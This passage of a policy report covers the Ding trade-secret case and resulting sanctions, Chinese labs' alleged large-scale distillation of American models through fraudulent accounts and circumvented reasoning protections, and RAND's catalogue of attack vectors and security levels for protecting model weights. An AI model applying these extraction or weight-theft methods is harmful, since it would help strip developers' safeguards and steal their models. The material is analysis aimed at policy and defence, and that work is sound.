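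The missing day may have mattered to Ding because, under US immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony". Such a conviction makes deportation of a permanent resident very likely.

### Sanctions on the companies

On 19 October 2026 the State Department used the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* to sanction Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to the incubator. The Act lets the government punish foreign companies for trade-secret theft without taking them to court. The department had used it once before, in February, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, one of the broker's executives and an affiliated company. That case also involved an insider, an employee of an American defence contractor who stole eight secret methods for exploiting unpatched software flaws, according to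 the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

The conditions in U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) are much easier to meet than those for economic espionage, because they don't require a foreign government's involvement or a jury's agreement. The President has to determine that a foreign person knowingly engaged in, benefited from or gave significant support to a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known.

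The Act covers only thefts on or after 5 January 2023, the day it became law, and by then Ding had been uploading files for more than seven months. The State Department's case must therefore rest on his last few months of uploads, on the December download or on both. The Act could not be used against Ding himself, because it applies only to foreign persons and treats permanent residents as American.

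For a foreign company the President must choose at least five of twelve measures. The entries for MiraclePlus's funds in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), published by the US Treasury's sanctions office, contain exactly five:

- a freeze on their property within US jurisdiction and a ban on all transactions with them, except imports of goods;
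- a ban on American financial institutions lending them more than $10 million in any 12 months;
- a ban on foreign-exchange dealings under US jurisdiction in which they have an interest;
- a ban on bank transfers and payments under the same conditions;
- a ban on Americans investing in or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

The other four measures mostly forbid what the first already covers, probably because at least five are required. OFAC also issued a licence that gives businesses time to wind down existing dealings. The Act also allows for placement on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled technology, but that is not among the measures against the funds.

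MiraclePlus has more to lose than Zhisuan. Run by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, it succeeded the Chinese programme of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up investor. It has backed companies such as SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers, and the robot maker AgiBot. The State Department says that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and that Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's technology when he applied to the incubator. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, says it had no warning and wants the sanctions lifted. An investment contract or bank record would settle whether it invested, but the government can impose sanctions without testing such evidence at a trial.

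### China's reply and its draft rules

China's commerce ministry rejected the sanctions the next day. It called them "egregious", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment, not stolen trade secrets. That claim is compatible with the jury's finding that Ding stole trade secrets, because his theft does not show that Chinese AI depends on stolen secrets.

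On 26 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published its own draft rules. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026), they would apply when a foreign company, organisation or individual infringes Chinese trade secrets and so endangers, or poses an "actual threat" to, China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The ministry could then restrict trade and investment, bar staff from entering China, revoke work and residence permits and impose fines. A target that stops the infringement and pays compensation could ask for relief, and Chinese companies could apply for permission to keep dealing with it. The ministry invited comments until 24 November.

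The draft leaves a lot to the ministry's discretion. It does not set a standard of evidence, a time limit for investigations or a maximum fine. It also does not define "Chinese trade secrets", so it is unclear whether the term depends on who owns the information or where it is, as Legal 500's *China's Ministry Of Commerce Proposes Sanctions On Foreign Companies* (2026) observes. A Chinese developer whose engineer leaves for an American company might be able to use the rules against that company, even if everything it did with the secrets happened in California.

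The two governments have much the same tool, which lets officials exclude a foreign company from their market over a theft that no court has examined. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), written by lawyers who advise companies on sanctions, describes the power to act before the threatened harm occurs as a notable difference from the American law. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the American Act also covers thefts that are only "reasonably likely" to produce a threat.

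The draft appeared exactly a week after the American sanctions, which makes it look like retaliation, but it also continues a series of Chinese trade measures from 2025 and 2026. A former head of a research academy under the commerce ministry gave another reason in *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. He said existing rules dealt mainly with general infringement, while the draft connected trade secrets to national security.

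Those existing rules took effect on 1 June 2026 and would closely fit Ding's conduct. According to Mondaq's *China Raises The Stakes On Trade Secret Protection* (2026), they treat unauthorised transfer of secrets to personal cloud storage as misappropriation in itself. They also protect algorithms, data and the results of failed experiments if these have commercial value.

### Whether any of this deters theft

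Ding's punishment gives other employees an idea of what they would risk. A thief who expected the same sentence, and put the chance of conviction at 40 percent, would face an average of less than five months in prison. The 40 percent figure is only an illustration, and prison is not the only consequence. Ding waited two and a half years between indictment and sentence, and his lawyers told the court that he had already suffered major professional and personal consequences. A well-paid engineer with a family in California has a lot to lose. Someone who has already moved to China has less to fear, because China and the United States have no extradition treaty.

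Prosecutors have alleged similar conduct in a case involving Iran. In February 2026 they charged three Iranian engineers in San Jose, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor, with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. The Hacker News' *Former Google Engineers Indicted Over Trade Secret Transfers to Iran* (2026) reports that the sisters had worked at Google, and that all three allegedly sent confidential files from Google and other companies to personal devices, each other's work devices and Iran. The Google secrets covered processor security and cryptography for the Tensor chip in its Pixel phones, so the case concerns chips more than AI models. All three have pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV's *3 Iranian Techies Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From US Companies*.

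NDTV also reports that the three are accused of espionage, but the charges it lists do not include economic espionage. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that anyone meant to help the Iranian government, which they failed to prove about China in the case against Ding. The obstruction charge carries up to 20 years, twice the maximum for a theft count. It is based on what the defendants allegedly did after Google detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity and cut off her access in August 2023. Prosecutors say she signed a false statement that she had shared nothing, and that she and her husband spent months photographing screens that showed the secrets. If that is true, they continued even after Google had detected her. Neither case can show whether Ding's prosecution discourages others, because he and the three engineers allegedly began taking files before he was charged.

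Foreign companies that benefit from stolen secrets have faced little risk of criminal punishment. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic-espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports that the dismissal was "with prejudice", which means the department cannot bring the same charges again. In the Ding case prosecutors charged only Ding. Sanctions reach further than criminal cases, but they hurt a company less if it does little American business. An investment firm that needs dollars and foreign partners may now look more closely at a founder who advertises a former employer's technology. A company that sells only in China can mostly carry on, and a ministry or intelligence service has nothing for the Treasury to freeze. The US government had used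 the Act only twice by October 2026, and Congress set it to expire in January 2030.

A prosecution also burdens the victim. To convict Ding, the government had to identify Google's secrets and prove that they were valuable, and Google had to help. Judges can seal technical documents, but the public record now lists the parts of its system that Google considers worth protecting and describes how an employee copied more than a thousand documents over almost a year. The law also requires the owner to have taken reasonable protective measures, so the defence can argue that its security was inadequate. A developer that fears embarrassment, or doubts that its precautions would convince a jury, has reason to dismiss the employee quietly instead of calling the FBI.

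## Is training on a rival's outputs theft, and how much does it yield?

A competitor can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which requires only buying access and training its own model on the replies. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but American developers forbid customers to build competing models this way. In 2026 Anthropic and three US government agencies between them accused eight Chinese developers of doing so on a very large scale, often through fake accounts. Most of the figures on that scale come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them. Nobody has measured how much the Chinese models gained. Under current US law the copying itself probably isn't theft, though some ways of getting access may be crimes.

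### How one model learns from another

Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of Australia is", a large "teacher" model might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. The two wrong answers also carry information, because they show that Sydney is the more natural mistake. In the original method a smaller "student" model learns to match all of these numbers. Training goes as follows:

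1. The developer gives both models the same input. Each model computes a raw score zᵢ for every token i and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). T is a setting called the temperature. Raising it from 1 to 2 turns 90, 8 and 2 percent into 69, 21 and 10, so the student learns more from the unlikely options.
2. The developer computes the loss, a number that measures the student's error: L = λT² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − λ) × (−log q*). Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and q* is the student's probability for the correct token at temperature 1. The number λ sets how much imitating the teacher counts against getting the right answer. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.
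3. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce L, and the process repeats over many examples.

If the student gives the three cities probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the sum in the first bracket is 0.60 at temperature 1. It would fall to its minimum of 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text of the reply, here "Canberra", while the probabilities stay on the developer's server. The customer can then only train the student to make the teacher's reply more likely, using the loss L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and yₜ is token number t of the reply. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and developers also use it with examples written by people. A customer who asked for Australia's capital 100 times would see Sydney about eight times and could estimate the hidden probabilities, but would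 pay for 100 replies. Training on text alone is therefore less efficient, but anyone who can buy replies can do it.

A student model learns more from written-out reasoning than from answers alone. A student that sees only that the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 42 has almost nothing to imitate. A solution with 3,000 tokens of working gives it much more, including which method to try and how to check the result, and it can use those steps on other problems. The distiller can also discard any solution that ends in a wrong answer. Many American developers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning their models produce before replying, and distillers try to make the models reveal it.

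CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, describes other uses of a rival's model. A company can use it to write practice problems, remove errors from existing training data, or grade a student model during reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many solutions and is trained to favor those that score well. The grader may return only a number, but the student learns from its own attempts and is not limited to imitating the rival. So the amount of text a company extracts is only a rough guide to what it gains.

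### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, each a request and a reply. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. To identify the companies, it used internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same users. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

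In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
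| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused, no count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | Accused of buying transcripts from resellers, no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. They cover different periods, so they don't show which company distilled fastest. They also depend on how much traffic Anthropic can attribute. In an earlier letter to two senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. Alibaba's September count is higher, so either its campaign grew very quickly after June or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to it.

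Anthropic said that some of these exchanges were requests from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which the companies had secretly passed to Claude, presenting its replies as their own models' work. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the replies for training. If this is right, the two companies also sent Anthropic material that an American intelligence service would want, including surveillance data from a user Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military and working passwords for a Russian government database.

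Other American developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used intermediaries to get around the company's restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not say who was behind it, CNAS reports.

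In a White House memorandum of 23 April known as NSTM-4, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He said they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He also acknowledged that the resulting models lack the full capabilities of the originals, Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. President Trump was due in Beijing the next month to seek economic concessions, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted, so the memorandum may also have been useful in the negotiations. The State Department then sent a cable to warn other countries about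 using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft*.

The most detailed official accusation is advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 8 September. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024 from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core" of these companies' development strategy.

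The US agencies' specific claims about distillation need some care. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its models V3 and R1 and listed Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, before any of those three existed. Those models could have helped with later versions, but of the listed targets, only some variants of GPT-4 were old enough to have contributed to the original R1. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results.

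The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' reports. It cites MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had described in February. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but the public cannot tell how much of the advisory rests on it. They were cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a weaker claim than direction.

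The Next Web reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Dawn, DeepSeek had earlier said that V3 learned from ordinary web pages and that it had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models. Some of those pages may still have contained text written by ChatGPT, and the statement does not cover Claude or later models.

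The companies could also argue that everyone does it, and some of the accusers partly agree. The three agencies called distillation a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. In court in 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The dispute is therefore mostly about the scale of the distillation, the use of false identities and who is doing it.

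### What the replies would cost

If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 2,000 tokens, the three companies obtained 32 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, about what Anthropic has charged for output from its Opus models, those tokens would cost $800,000. Epoch AI roughly estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about 600 times as much.

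The result depends heavily on the length of an exchange, because one request in a long programming session can contain an entire codebase. CNAS reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the 16 million exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens.

| Exchanges | At 2,000 tokens each | At Lambert's lower estimate | At Lambert's upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (February) | $0.8 million | $3.8 million | $10 million |
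| 190 million (September) | $9.5 million | $45 million | $119 million |

The actual bills were probably lower, because developers charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, and resellers offer access at a fraction of the official price. Where resellers used stolen cards or access keys, someone else paid. Even the highest figure in the table is well below the cost of the largest training runs, but it is still substantial. The distiller also has to pay for chips and engineers to train its own model.

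The agencies called DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. According to DeepSeek's own report on V3, the figure covers only the final training and excludes earlier research. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost about $94,000 on Lambert's upper estimate. The agencies must therefore mean much larger extraction from other models, or what American developers spent building the models that produced the data.

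### How much capability gets across

Distillation cannot copy an entire model. Toner told the Senate that it works only as one part of a longer training process, where it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages. Unlike someone who steals the weights, a distiller needs a capable model of its own and gains only the skills its queries cover. The distiller also has to wait until the rival puts a model on sale. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public.

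The clearest test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data and compare the two. CNAS explains that nobody outside the companies can do this because the starting model and its training data are private, the distilled data is scattered across several American providers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The available measurements are limited. CNAS reports that Epoch AI tested some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the training data hardly mentions those subjects, because better general reasoning helps there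 too. Anthropic published no figures for either result, so the size of the gains is unknown, and so is the kind of student model it used.

Another approach is to compare the amount of extracted data with what developers normally use. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. CNAS argues that even a third of the tokens in the February report would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", but on Lambert's estimates a third would be about 8 to 21 times as much. Dividing by three is also misleading, because DeepSeek accounted for less than one percent of the exchanges. Its share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

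In July, Bahrad Sokhansanj doubted in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that distillation matters very much, because DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax but makes some of China's most powerful models. The September report weakens this argument. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times its February count. However, some of those exchanges served customers, and neither count covers what DeepSeek may have taken from other American developers.

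CNAS also infers that distillation is valuable because skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market kept doing it, which "would be a remarkable strategic error" if it were not worthwhile. But if the data cost a few million dollars or less, even a small improvement would justify the expense. Stronger evidence comes from inside China, where Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is also less developed, which CNAS takes as a sign that developers get such data from American models.

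Benchmark results don't show how much Chinese models gain from distillation. These models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to use scarce chips on skills that customers pay for. CNAS accepts that outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Such a lag would be expected whether Chinese companies copy each new model after its release or have fewer chips.

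Toner concluded in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so closely. She thought several other factors, including real innovation, were at least as important. At the time, the largest known campaigns involved 16 million exchanges. The later figures make a larger contribution more plausible but don't measure it. Other developers can benefit too, because many models from Moonshot and other Chinese companies are open-weight. Anyone who downloads one can see the full probabilities and use the original 2015 method, which makes a skill that one company slowly extracted from Claude's text much easier to copy.

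### Which laws it breaks

A developer's clearest complaint is breach of contract. The developer can close the account, but a lawsuit is of little use against a customer who uses a false name and is in a country whose courts may not help.

Intellectual property law covers distillation poorly, as Sokhansanj explains. A distiller never sees the software code that copyright might protect. Most of the model's replies have no copyright owner, because US law does not treat an AI system as an author. Patents protect particular methods, and imitating a model's behaviour does not by itself copy them.

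Trade-secret law is more promising but still difficult to apply, because a model gives ordinary replies to anyone with an account. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes. Each quote was public, but the collector had allegedly copied enough of the database to compete with its owner. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to distillation, because it concerned a private database and alleged copying of code. Toner suggests that a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data might be acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

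Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain things like a model's full private reasoning, but he saw no evidence of that. Two months later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had found ways around its technical controls and recovered reasoning that customers would normally see only in summary. If Anthropic could prove this in court, it would have a much better trade-secret case than one based on ordinary replies, because it had tried to keep the reasoning secret and an ordinary user would not have received it.

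Computer-misuse law covers access, not copying. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not break the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose, so violating a developer's terms is generally not enough. But a distiller who returns under a false name after the developer has cut off access looks more like an intruder. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records.

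CNAS suggests that prosecutors could also treat the use of fraudulent credentials as wire fraud. Stolen credit cards and access keys have identifiable victims, so the word "theft" fits them better than it fits the transfer of a model's skills. Enforcing a charge would be harder than choosing one, because defendants may be abroad. Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models in December 2024, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

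### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Developers already try to detect distillers and close their accounts. Anthropic says that after it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to prove their identity and has made its models' reasoning harder to extract. Stricter checks also catch honest customers and make the product harder to use, as Toner warned.

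The three agencies went further and advised developers to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A distiller that knew about the change could move to another account. The Next Web objects that any ordinary customer mistaken for a distiller gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. The agencies said developers should tell legitimate researchers about such changes, but SecureWorld notes that a large business customer or someone testing the model can look much like a distiller.

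Letting companies share what they detect has wider support. A distiller can spread its requests over several developers, cloud companies and resellers, so each sees only part of the campaign. Competitors hesitate to exchange this information because of antitrust law and a law that protects customers' communications. CNAS proposes official guidance confirming that companies can legally share technical signs of distillation, and an industry forum where members compare coded fingerprints of suspicious requests without revealing their content. Sokhansanj favours similar measures, and Toner prefers this kind of sharing because it also helps against other misuse.

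The proposals for sanctions disagree about whom to sanction first. CNAS would start by freezing the resellers' assets and barring American companies from selling AI services to the Chinese developers. It would freeze the developers' own assets only if they kept distilling American models. Just Security would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. Next, an emergency presidential order would let the government cut off their American cloud computing and sanction individual executives and engineers, with a full asset freeze as the last resort. Both plans would escalate only if the distillation continued, which is hard to verify when the companies whose models are being distilled can't always tell who is sending the requests. Just Security also warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, a much more serious threat than any action against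 American AI companies, which do little business in China.

Congress was considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April. The bill would require the State Department to publish a list of distillers and would authorise sanctions against them. Sokhansanj accepts that sanctions may be a useful tool but doubts they would stop distillation. American developers of open-weight models also distil, and he worries more that a legal definition of distillation as theft would spread into ordinary lawsuits and let a few large companies control what others may learn from their models' outputs. He would first have a government testing centre measure how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities and whether safeguards survive it.

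American developers also face a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on text and images from the internet, often without permission, and authors, artists and media companies are suing them for it. After the February accusation, Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". His company xAI competes with Anthropic and has itself distilled OpenAI's models, but the merit of the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that American courts can deal with copyright infringement by American firms, and that the government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from the Chinese military. The first point is fair where false identities were involved. The last would justify government action even if the American developers had no moral complaint, but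 it concerns a rival's military strength and doesn't show that anyone stole anything. CNAS builds the same concern about rival states into its definition of adversarial distillation, which covers only extraction for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction, so xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models would not count.

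## How could a state steal weights, and what would stop it?

A state that wants a whole model, or an unreleased one, cannot rely on distillation and has to steal the weights. It could break into the developer's computers, bribe an employee, tamper with a chip on its way to the data centre or, at the extreme, send soldiers. Ordinary good security practice stops most amateurs and opportunists. To stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, a developer would need isolated buildings and special chips and would have to accept slower research, and experts disagree about whether even that would work.

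The main public reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. It concentrated on weights because a thief who has them needs only chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) to run the model, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

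### Five levels of attacker

RAND sorts operations, not the organisations behind them, into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The same intelligence service can therefore run a routine operation at OC4 and an exceptional one at OC5.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget, up to | Existing advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
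| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but legitimate access |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | State powers, such as legal cover and intercepting communications |
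| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A state would therefore have to weigh an OC5 operation against a frontier developer against other targets, such as weapons programmes. The OC5 budget is about twice what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4, so a state with enough chips and skilled staff could train a model for less than the most expensive theft would cost. Such a theft makes more sense for a state that lacks the chips or the staff, or that badly wants to know what its rival has. In practice, the theft would probably cost much less than the full OC5 budget, because states reuse tools and access they have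 already paid for.

### 38 ways to get closer to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. With help from experts, it estimated how likely an operation at each level would be to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (over 80 percent). The last three columns below count the vectors that scored 4 or 5, meaning a chance above 60 percent.

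| Category | Vectors | Why it matters | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Large programs have flaws, including some their makers don't know about | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An intruder with a real password looks like an employee | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A flaw in the login system exposes everything behind it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
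| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A forgotten copy or a wrong setting can make good defences irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | AI software is new, and models take in text from strangers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Machines give off signals, and isolation is rarely perfect | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Someone who can touch a machine can avoid many software defences | 1 | 2 | 5 |
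| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Developers rely on code and equipment that others made | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Employees already have access | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | | 13 | 18 | 29 |

An OC1 operation scores no higher than 3 on any attack vector, and an OC2 operation scores 4 on only two, tricking people and attacking unpatched software. The step from OC4 to OC5 makes the most difference to human intelligence (spying on and through people) and physical access. At OC5, all five human-intelligence vectors score 5. Getting an agent hired by the developer, for example, scores 1 at OC3, 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. A company that spends its whole security budget on software would be badly exposed to an OC5 operation.

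Nine attack vectors are unlikely to work for anyone below OC4 but become more feasible at OC4 or OC5, according to the scores in RAND's table, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text. They include armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like a machine's radio emissions. Even a military takeover of the building scores 2 at OC5.

These scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic defences, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so they are not the chances of stealing a frontier model. Each score also covers only a single operation. If an attack has a 30 percent chance of working and a state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

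The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. RAND warns the estimates may be too low, because states have methods that outside experts don't know about. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of never became public. The estimates also assume a foreign attacker. A developer would find it much harder to protect weights from its own government if that government's intelligence services were willing to use state power at home.

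RAND's 2024 scores for distillation, a 2 at both OC3 and OC4, already look dated. RAND noted at the time that this could change very rapidly. If the accusations of 2026 are right, private companies now do it routinely.

### Five levels of defence

RAND matches each level of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
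|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Commercial data centres, regular software updates, login with more than a password, access only for people who need it | No number set |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, logs of all sensitive use, tracking of copies, outside security reviews | No number set |
| SL3 | Few and simple ways to reach the weights, approval by more than one person, a programme against insider threats, elite outside testers | Two |
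| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, audited hardware | Four |
| SL5 | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, in-house or extremely reliable suppliers, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence | Eight |

SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer needs SL3 to defend against an insider like Linwei Ding. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but it is more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones.

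The number of layers grows because defenders expect a state to get through some of them. Suppose an attacker has a 70 percent chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through two is then 49 percent, through four 24 percent and through eight 6 percent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, the attacker needs to bribe only that administrator. Extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one complete route to the weights.

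### How the main defences work

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them. Suppose a foreign intelligence service had a one in 1,000 chance each year of recruiting any particular employee with access. If 1,000 employees had access, it would have a 63 percent chance of recruiting at least one within a year. With 30 employees, the chance would be 3 percent. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless developers cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers work with the weights through software that gives them results but does not let them copy the files. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions also helps, because an intelligence service then has to recruit or deceive both.

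Another defence is to limit outgoing bandwidth, which works because the weights are so large. Slowing an outgoing line from one gigabit per second to one megabit per second lengthens the transfer of a one-terabyte model from about two hours to about three months. If a token takes up about four bytes, the slower line can still carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for 600 people each receiving 50 tokens per second. Hardware should enforce the limit, because an intruder with administrator access could change a limit set in software. As Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the limit works even if nobody notices the attempted theft, provided that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

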